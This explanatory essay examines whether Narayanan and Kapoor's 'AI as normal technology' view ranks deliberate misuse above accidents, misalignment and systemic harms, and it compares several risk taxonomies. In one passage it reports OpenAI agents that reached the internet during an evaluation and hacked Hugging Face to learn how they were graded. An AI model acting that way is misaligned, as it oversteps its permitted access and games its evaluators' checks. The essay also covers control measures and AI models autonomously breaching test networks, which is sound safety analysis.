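# Does the "AI as normal technology" view rank misuse first?

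## The normal-technology view and the claim that it puts misuse first

The normal-technology view is that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions deploy it, as with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, named the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they were responding to both AI's boosters and its doomers, meaning everyone who expects AI to bring the end of work, history or human life.

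Much of that debate is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor call the concept, as people usually understand it, incoherent. They do not call AI unimportant, though the word "normal" has caused some confusion about this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that they never meant "mundane" or "predictable". Cars and social media changed societies in ways that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and they expect the same of AI. They cite chatbot companions and "AI psychosis", a harm they link to chatbots that flatter their users, as effects that surprised most observers.

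Any ranking of AI risks drawn from "AI as Normal Technology" has to start with the essay's account of how a technology comes to affect the world.

### Why the authors expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that much writing about AI fails to distinguish. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is developing products that use those methods. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, sometimes only after firms, habits and laws have changed. Invention can be fast, but they predict that diffusion will take decades.

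Part of their evidence comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They and their colleagues had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool shows why institutions hold back. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a system for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already recognized the condition it was supposed to predict.

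Outside such fields, habit slows adoption. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. They also cite the history of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to rebuild their plants around the production line and change how they hired, trained and organized workers.

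The adoption figures are now more than two years old and are weak evidence. The historical analogy is stronger evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for the old patterns to hold unless specific evidence points the other way. Much of their calm about risk depends on this assumption. Slow diffusion gives regulators and firms time to notice a harm and respond while few people depend on the system. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that regulators might respond too late if adoption in some consequential field were very rapid, but in 2025 they had seen no example of such rapid adoption.

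### Capability, power and control

The view's second support is a distinction between an AI system's capability and its power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, a difference Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge and tools. On this view, intelligence alone is therefore the wrong thing to measure.

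Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of runaway AI into two steps. In the first, rising capability gives AI systems more power, and in the second, that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they disagree with people who fear superintelligence about where to intervene. Those people tend to think that nobody can keep a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, so they focus on alignment, which here means making even a very powerful system act as people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene at the first step, by denying capable systems the power to do catastrophic harm.

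"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes two forecasts that would count against this part of its argument if they proved wrong. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly people who work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second matters more here because a system that could talk its overseers into anything would get around most of the barriers they maintain.

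Those barriers are mostly ordinary engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the extremes of leaving safety to the model's own judgment and having a person approve every action, which either wastes the benefit of automation or leads the person to approve actions without checking them. They propose controls between these extremes: audits, real-time monitoring, fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, circuit breakers that halt it past a set threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human jobs. They argue that firms will want it because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying, and that regulation should also encourage it.

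"AI as Normal Technology" therefore argues that benefits and dangers arise mainly from deploying AI, and much less from developing it. This claim shapes the paper's treatment of risk more than any other. A long causal chain runs from a new capability to an effect on society, and people can intervene at many points along it.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since qualified this claim. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This matters for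 any ranking of risks because the harm arose during a test and involved no malicious user.

### Five kinds of risk, and what the essay leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the dangers of AI into five kinds, in this order:

1. Accidents are unintended harms from an AI system that someone deployed for an ordinary purpose. The authors give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing them.
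2. Arms races occur when competing companies or governments deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight. The authors worry about them as a cause of accidents and compare them to the neglect of safety in the early steamboat and meatpacking industries.
3. Misuse involves a user with ill intent, such as a criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails or a terrorist who seeks help with a biological weapon. (The word can also stretch much further.)
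4. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user although no one involved wants harm. The authors concentrate on the catastrophic version, in which an advanced system pursues a badly specified goal at humanity's expense.
5. Systemic harms are large-scale social damage that no single AI system causes. The authors' examples include rising inequality, mass job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press.

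"AI as Normal Technology" discusses accidents first because it has just described methods of control. Misuse comes third, but the order does not rank the risks by importance.

Readers also cannot rank the risks by multiplying likelihood by damage, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and, on principle, attach no probabilities to it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from a record of similar crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but there is neither a record of AI catastrophes nor a precise model of them. Estimates of their likelihood are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor's median forecast also reveals little about how likely they think any particular disaster is, because a catastrophe would be at the edge of the range of possible futures.

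"AI as Normal Technology" also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need a separate analysis. This is a large gap for a question about deliberate harm, because armed forces are among the actors most likely to use AI to hurt people on purpose. The essay contains no judgment about them that could support or weaken the claim that it puts misuse first.

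The policies proposed in "AI as Normal Technology" also suggest what its authors fear. Their main goal is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It covers early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who want to use AI, and support for institutions such as the free press. They reject nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread too widely, and that a world relying on a few models is exposed to the same flaws everywhere.

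The two goals can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that openly released models, which they favor as a source of resilience, would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one ever appeared. Central control might contain it, but would concentrate power in a few hands. The choice between these policies depends heavily on which danger one puts first. In a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote that there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks, but "we're on track".

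### The project since 2025

The essay's authors have kept revising it in public. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay and shifted their focus from AI's present-day effects to its medium-term future. They are expanding the framework into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, an invited keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on July 9, 2026. He argued that it is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. He said that he takes the possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone will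 suddenly put everyone out of work. He also told the audience, "We're not AI skeptics."

The proviso narrows the claim. Ten months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their account of cause and effect would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. In Seoul, Narayanan still emphasized these limits, but he now named a development that could overturn the framework. Any ranking of risks the view supports therefore applies to a world where that development has not occurred.

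In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organization. One of its first aims is to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment as only one part of a broad set of defenses and say that resilience, the most neglected part, "must become central". They still hold that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities.

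### Why misuse seems to come first

These premises can easily lead someone to rank misuse first. If AI is a tool and people keep control of it, then no AI will seize power by itself, and a catastrophe seems to require a person who wants one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, attributes this inference to eight speakers, who reason that AI lacks a will of its own and that any danger to civilization must therefore come from human misuse.

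Narayanan and Kapoor share the first half of that reasoning. This doesn't settle whether they also accept the second half, and so rank deliberate misuse above accidents, misalignment and systemic harms, or whether "misuse-first" fairly describes other people who doubt that superintelligence is coming.

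## What counts as misuse, and what ranking it first can mean

Whether anyone ranks misuse first depends on which acts count as misuse and on what "first" measures, so two people who fear the same things can disagree about whether they are "misuse-first".

### A narrow and a broad sense

Narayanan and Kapoor use "misuse" in a narrow sense in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where it requires a user who intends harm, whether a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state.

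In the broad sense, misuse is any use of AI by people or organizations to advance their own ends at others' expense, even if it is legal and not meant to injure anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call this misuse, but in discussing policy they write that they worry more about "people using AI for their own ends" than about superintelligence. Their examples range from terrorism and cyberwarfare to business practices that widen inequality, which they consider the most common case. A reader who counts all of these as misuse will find far more of it in the essay than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

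A gang that uses a chatbot to write phishing emails clearly commits misuse in both senses. The gang wants money and may not care whether anyone suffers, but it can only get the money by cheating people. The narrow sense therefore has to include harming others as a means to something else, or it would exclude most crime.

An exploitative pricing algorithm is harder to classify. Suppose a retailer's software estimates how badly each customer needs a product and charges the desperate ones more. This is misuse in the broad sense, because the firm gains what its customers lose. It is probably not misuse in the narrow sense, even though the firm, like the phishing gang, knows that its profit leaves people worse off. The main difference is that the customers see the price and agree to pay it, while the gang deceives its victims. So whether something is misuse in the narrow sense depends partly on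 consent and law, not only on the user's intent.

Mass surveillance by a lawful government can cross that boundary without any change in the technology. Officials intend no harm if they sincerely want to prevent crime, but they do if they use the same cameras and software to find and punish critics. The broad sense applies whenever the government strengthens its own position at citizens' expense, and the government's supporters and opponents will disagree about when it is doing so.

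A leader who uses AI to seize power by force is clearly misusing it in the narrow sense. One who uses it to win elections and then legally rewrites the rules may intend no injury, and is misusing it only in the broad sense. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor list democratic backsliding and authoritarianism among systemic harms, so they would seem to classify both outcomes as systemic. They define misuse by what the user intends and systemic harm by how far the damage extends beyond any one AI system, so a single event can meet both definitions.

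Suppose a careless operator tells an AI agent to collect some data, and the agent breaks into another company's network to get it. On Narayanan and Kapoor's definitions, this is an accident if the system malfunctioned, and misalignment if the agent did what the instruction literally asked but the operator had failed to express what they wanted. Neither is misuse in the narrow sense. The case is misuse in the broad sense only if the operator skipped precautions for their own benefit, for example to save money, and left other people to bear the risk.

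### Where published taxonomies draw the line

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defines misuse more broadly, as unethical use, of which malice is only the clearest case. The cases of the pricing algorithm and the careless operator could both count as misuse, depending on one's ethics. The paper defines accidents as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

They mainly argue that these two categories miss a great deal because both focus on the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. The three perspectives differ in what would have prevented the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives or access would have prevented misuse, and a more careful or competent engineer would have prevented an accident. If changing any one person's behavior would leave the risk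 about as high as before, the cause is structural.

Their example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI might help one state track another's missiles and submarines, and the second state might then escalate early in a crisis because it fears losing them. This could start a war without anyone misusing AI or any AI system failing, and the war itself might not involve AI.

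Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a complement to the other two perspectives, so one event can be described in several ways. For example, when an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, the death looked like an accident but had structural causes. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

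*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause into four groups: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It puts concentration of power under malicious use. It calls misuse by terrorists and other private actors "bottom-up" and misuse by governments and corporations "top-down". Top-down misuse includes state surveillance, small groups locking in their control over society, and firms manipulating customers into spending more than is good for them. The pricing algorithm is close to that last example, so the category is much broader than the name "malicious use" suggests. The paper's discussion of malicious use also covers recklessness, such as a well-meaning research team openly releasing a biological model that someone else turns into a weapon.

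The two kinds of misuse can also call for opposite remedies. Keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands reduces the danger from terrorists, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments could overcorrect this way and make a lasting totalitarian regime more likely. Ranking misuse first in their sense therefore doesn't settle which policy to choose.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) returns to the narrow sense. It is the second edition of an assessment that grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, England. The report defines malicious use as using something to intentionally cause harm. It distinguishes this from malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, and from systemic risks, which arise from how AI changes behavior, organizations and social structures. Kapoor belonged to the writing group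 and Narayanan was a senior adviser, but the report does not necessarily represent any contributor's views.

That report does not rank misuse first, although half of its eight sections on risk concern malicious use. Bengio and colleagues state that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, and they limited this edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covered market concentration and privacy under systemic risks, and neither has its own section in 2026. The categories also overlap. The section on manipulation comes under malicious use, yet it includes people's growing dependence on AI, which can happen without anyone intending it.

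The same worry can therefore change category from one scheme to the next:

| Worry | Knight First Amendment Institute essay | Hendrycks and colleagues | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Systemic | Malicious use | Structural (as loss of privacy) | No separate section |
| Concentration of power | Systemic | Malicious use | Structural (as monopoly) | No separate section |
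| Cyberattacks between states | Misuse | AI race | Structural | Malicious use |
| Mass job losses | Systemic | AI race | Structural | Systemic |
| AI that escapes human control | Misalignment | Rogue AIs, or malicious use if someone releases it on purpose | Accident | Malfunction |

Someone who most fears a government using AI to watch and control everybody ranks misuse first in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, but systemic harms first in Narayanan and Kapoor's.

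### Four meanings of "first"

A risk can rank first because it is the most likely to do harm. By this measure, everyday harms such as fraud rank far above exotic ones such as a bioterrorist attack. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but that systematic data on how often this happens and how much damage it does remain limited.

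Ranking by severity instead means comparing how bad each risk would be if it came about. Fraud is then no longer a candidate for first place, while engineered pandemics and an AI that escapes control rank higher. Severe damage can also build up slowly, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe from an accumulative one.

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. This is close to the usual technical meaning of risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

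Finally, ranking a risk first can mean that it most deserves policy effort. That depends on the danger and on how well the available remedies work, what they cost and what else they damage. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the journalist Derek Thompson that AI poses misuse risks, but disagree with his case for extraordinary regulation. They would demand stronger justification for a measure if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. These tests all concern the remedy, so a person can apply them and reject a drastic measure against misuse while still thinking misuse is the greatest danger.

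Policy effort is also an unreliable guide to what people fear most, because one defense can protect against several risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure protect against both misaligned AI and malicious users. A government might fund these defenses mainly because it fears either one.

### An example with invented figures

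These four measures can put different risks first. All the figures in the following example are invented, and they cover a single decade.

| Risk | Chance that it happens | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (narrow sense) | 2% | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Accidents | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Misalignment | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |
| Systemic harms | 90% | Not measured in deaths | None calculated |

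In this table, systemic harms are the most likely. Misalignment is the worst if it happens, and its expected deaths are 400 times those of misuse. Misuse comes first only if one sets misalignment aside and ranks the rest by deaths. Someone might set misalignment aside as speculative, meaning that its true probability may be zero. Misuse then ranks above accidents, with 100 times as many deaths if it happens and ten times as many expected deaths.

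Misuse keeps even that lead only if systemic harms are left out of the comparison. Inequality and a weakened press have no ready death toll to enter in the table. But anyone who judges these harms to be as bad as 23,000 deaths would rank them above misuse, because a 90 percent chance of that loss is equivalent to 20,700 expected deaths, compared with 20,000 for misuse.

The ranking depends on the definition of misuse as much as on the arithmetic. Most systemic harms come from people and organizations that use AI to advance their own interests, so the broad sense of misuse includes most of these harms. Misuse then also becomes the most likely risk, but only because the category is larger.

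Ranking risks by how much policy effort would reduce them could produce yet another order. Suppose that misuse causes 20,000 expected deaths and accidents cause 2,000, and that a billion dollars could either halve the risk of accidents or reduce the risk of misuse by 1%. Spending the money on accidents would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, while spending it on misuse would prevent 200. Accidents should then get the money first, even though misuse is the larger risk.

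### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject such figures

Narayanan and Kapoor would not fill in this table, because they think there is no record of AI catastrophes, and no model, from which to calculate the odds. They give the full argument, as it applies to human extinction caused by AI, in their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

With no record of past cases, forecasters have turned to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroid risk can be modeled because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and how governments behave, which are much harder to model.

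That leaves personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 percent. Estimates near the top of the AI experts' range were at least a hundred times higher than those near the bottom of the forecasters' range.

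Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment about two forecasters to question whether we should trust the people with the best track records. The first always reports the true probability of an event. The second does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores on those events are nearly the same.

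The second forecaster's floor, ε, is 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, the first forecaster's average advantage is on the order of ε², or about one in ten thousand. Chance variation in the scores is much larger and shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two forecasters apart would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common grade, the advantage is on the order of ε³, and the number of forecasts needed rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

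If the invented table put the chance of catastrophic misalignment at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, its expected deaths would fall from 8 million to 8,000, and misuse would overtake it. No realistic track record could show which figure was right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom based on a number that nobody can justify to them. They compare expected-value reasoning about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, it ranks first at any probability above zero, and the ranking no longer depends on evidence.

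They object to basing public policy on such forecasts but accept them as an academic exercise. They also accept that forecasters can usefully predict milestones, such as AI's performance on particular tests or its economic effects. In principle, better evidence could make even extinction forecasts usable, though they don't expect it to. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the misalignment row and less strongly to common crimes, which can be counted.

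In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reaches a similar diagnosis but proposes a different remedy. Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, because the three hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars. Someone who judges by the visible sides would estimate one in three. Lohn argues that this kind of ignorance, rather than randomness, dominates AI risk.

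Lohn would therefore have experts report three numbers: how certain they are of a catastrophe, how certain they are that there will be none, and how much they do not know. An expert who is 25 percent certain of catastrophe and 75 percent certain of safety gives a probability of 25 percent, and so does one who is 0.1 percent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 percent certain of safety and ignorant about the rest. A policymaker who hears only "25 percent" cannot tell these two apart. Lohn's method shows how much the experts do not know, but it still relies on their judgment for all three numbers.

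Anyone who rejects the risk estimates still has to choose a policy. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer is to prefer policies that help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They later urged policymakers to adapt to unforeseen effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". This is good advice for measures that do little harm if the danger proves small, such as early-warning systems. It helps less where protecting against one risk makes another worse, because somebody then has to judge which risk matters more.

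Narayanan and Kapoor do make such judgments, but in words, so their ranking has to come from what they wrote about each risk.

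## How the view weighs deliberate misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor consider misuse, in the narrow sense, a real danger. Their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay groups it with accidents, arms races and misalignment as risks that could be catastrophic or even existential. Misuse also doesn't fit their definition of a speculative risk, which is one whose true probability may be zero. They give nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative. Like nuclear war, a terrorist attack depends on what people decide to do.

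They are nevertheless fairly calm about misuse, mainly because they think the best defenses against it have little to do with AI models.

### Why a model cannot recognize phishing

AI companies try to prevent misuse largely by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this training very brittle and doubt that better techniques will fix it, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

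The view's proponents give the example of a phishing attack on employees of a large company. The attacker scans social media for people who have posted personal details, has a model write each of them a tailored message, and then uses stolen passwords to get into their accounts. Only the attacker's software, which connects these steps, contains the plan. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which a marketing department might also send. A model that refused such requests to avoid helping the attacker would also be useless for marketing.

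A developer could give the model more context, for example by letting it read the user's personal data to judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because it violates the principle of least privilege and gives attackers a new way to steal the data.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses against misuse "downstream" of the model, where an attack reaches its target. The defenses against phishing are email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and staff training. Security engineers developed such defenses over decades against human attackers, and a filter can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use in training models to refuse, since it hinders casual attackers.

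The example is persuasive for a single email but less so for a whole attack. Narayanan and Kapoor write that none of the steps is inherently malicious, but breaking into accounts with stolen passwords plainly looks malicious. Attackers have also begun to leave the planning to AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that hackers increasingly use AI to run large parts of their attacks, often with people only overseeing the work. A company whose model runs most of an attack can see how the steps fit together.

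Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how they orchestrate an attack than for their technical skill, and it updated its automated detection accordingly. So a model's provider can sometimes recover the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say only the attacker has. It can't if the attacker spreads the steps over several services or runs an openly released model on their own computers.

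### Is bioterrorism an AI risk?

Phishing is common and most single attacks do limited damage, while an attack with a biological weapon would be rare but could be far worse. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the risk of bioweapons is real", and they expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But they deny that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk", because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. Restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment works against terrorists whether they learned from a chatbot or a website.

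This argument is about what causes the danger and how to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how likely or how deadly an attack would be, so someone could consider bioterrorism the gravest threat to humanity and still agree with them. They note the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and they would be glad if fear of AI made prevention more urgent. But they object to treating an existing risk as an AI risk and then prioritizing measures aimed at AI.

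The choice of cause still affects any ranking of AI risks, because a danger attributed to something other than AI drops off the list. A fairer method is to count only the risk that AI adds, which researchers call marginal risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a major biological attack in a given decade is 1 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it, and that an attack would kill a million people. AI then raises expected deaths from 10,000 to 15,000. A ranking that doesn't count bioterrorism as an AI risk leaves out those additional 5,000 deaths.

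The claim that existing defenses will also work against AI-assisted terrorists needs a similar qualification. If screening stops 95 of every 100 attempts and AI doubles the number of attempts, successful attacks also double, even though screening is as effective as before. The comparison with the internet is also imperfect because, unlike a web page, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and help a user correct mistakes.

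By the same reasoning, phishing would not be an AI risk either, because it is older than language models and the old defenses work against it. Yet phishing is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of AI misuse. The bioterrorism passage therefore mostly attributes the danger to another cause. It does suggest that they thought AI's contribution was small in 2025, but they gave no evidence of its size. In the same essay, they complained of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious users use AI.

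### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Derek Thompson challenged this part of the view in a May 2026 essay that otherwise praised it. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose work had recently seemed vulnerable.

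Thompson then asked what would follow if the view were wrong. He described an opposing camp that expects AI to start improving itself, and he contrasted this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60 percent chance that AI will start improving itself by 2028.

Thompson disagrees about cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new areas. He argues that every general-purpose technology brings risks that are hard to predict from earlier ones, and that AI is especially abnormal because its risks emerge without even its developers knowing. He thinks this can justify extraordinary regulation that stops companies from selling products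 the government considers too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered that they had made two separate arguments. They expect slow effects on jobs because diffusion, the process by which organizations adopt a technology, is slow. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how much resilience society builds in response. They say explicitly that an attacker can do harm without going through the diffusion process.

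Kapoor and Narayanan base their hopes for defenders on the history of computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs to expose its flaws, have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download them. Defenders still got more out of them because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing and could fix the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already absorbed one shift to superhuman bug-finding without restricting access to the tools.

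Kapoor and Narayanan concede that past shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders have been painful. When malicious programs first began to spread between computers, attackers briefly had a huge advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think government help with security might have reduced the damage. They accept that AI could upset the balance again, and they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are "at real risk" because many have weak defenses.

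Kapoor and Narayanan reject Thompson's remedy partly because they doubt it would work. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They also note that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. They mention an opposing precedent too, in which Americans accepted more FBI surveillance after terrorists took up dynamite.

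Kapoor and Narayanan thus dispute Thompson's remedy much more than his fears. They say less about his point that AI's dangers may surprise even its developers. They answer that resilience helps wherever and whenever a harm occurs. This is true of general measures, such as backups that let a hospital restore its computers, but less true of specific ones. For example, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop only the sequences that it knows or can work out are dangerous.

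### Why slow diffusion does least against misuse

Slow diffusion protects people mainly from harms that have to pass through an institution first, such as mass job losses. Criminals can skip that stage because they don't need a regulator's approval or their victims' trust, and they can use a very unreliable tool. A phishing campaign that fails with 99 of every 100 targets can still make money, whereas a hospital cannot rely on a sepsis detector that misses most cases. A single user can also do great damage. The low share of working hours that people spend with AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as evidence of slow change, is therefore a poor measure of the danger from misuse.

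Slow diffusion may even make misuse worse, because many of the defenders are the cautious institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital that takes years to adopt a new diagnostic tool will probably not adopt AI-assisted security quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies also depend on such institutions. In their reply to Thompson, they call on the US government to pass laws, fund defenses, build early-warning systems and coordinate its agencies, but they admit that the government isn't known for doing these things well.

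They also estimate that openly released models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. If a dangerous capability becomes widely available within months and weak organizations need years to prepare for it, attackers have the advantage in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in buying time. They think well-designed pre-release testing could give defenders a head start, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

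Biological attacks are harder to carry out quickly because of physical obstacles, not because AI is adopted slowly. Making a biological weapon requires materials, specialized equipment and practical skills that are difficult to learn from a text. Kapoor and Narayanan want to strengthen these obstacles now through better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of access to dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in the defenses. Their case for calm about biological misuse depends on these obstacles, while for cyberattacks it depends on defenders getting at least as much from AI as attackers do.

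### Cyberattack and defense in 2026

AI's ability to attack computer networks grew very quickly in 2026. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which it managed in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then built harder networks. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the April network, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the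 fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs at 5 hours and 18 minutes, with computing costs of about $50.

For the test, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. Narayanan and Kapoor had also asked in 2025 for measurements of the balance between attack and defense instead of offensive ability alone, and a test without active defenders can't provide them.

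Even so, the result weakens the comparison with fuzzers. A fuzzer finds flaws in a program, but a person still has to turn a flaw into a break-in. The two OpenAI models found a route through a whole network and followed it to the end. Defenders can use the same models to attack their own networks, but they still have to repair the flaws the models find, which is often the slow part.

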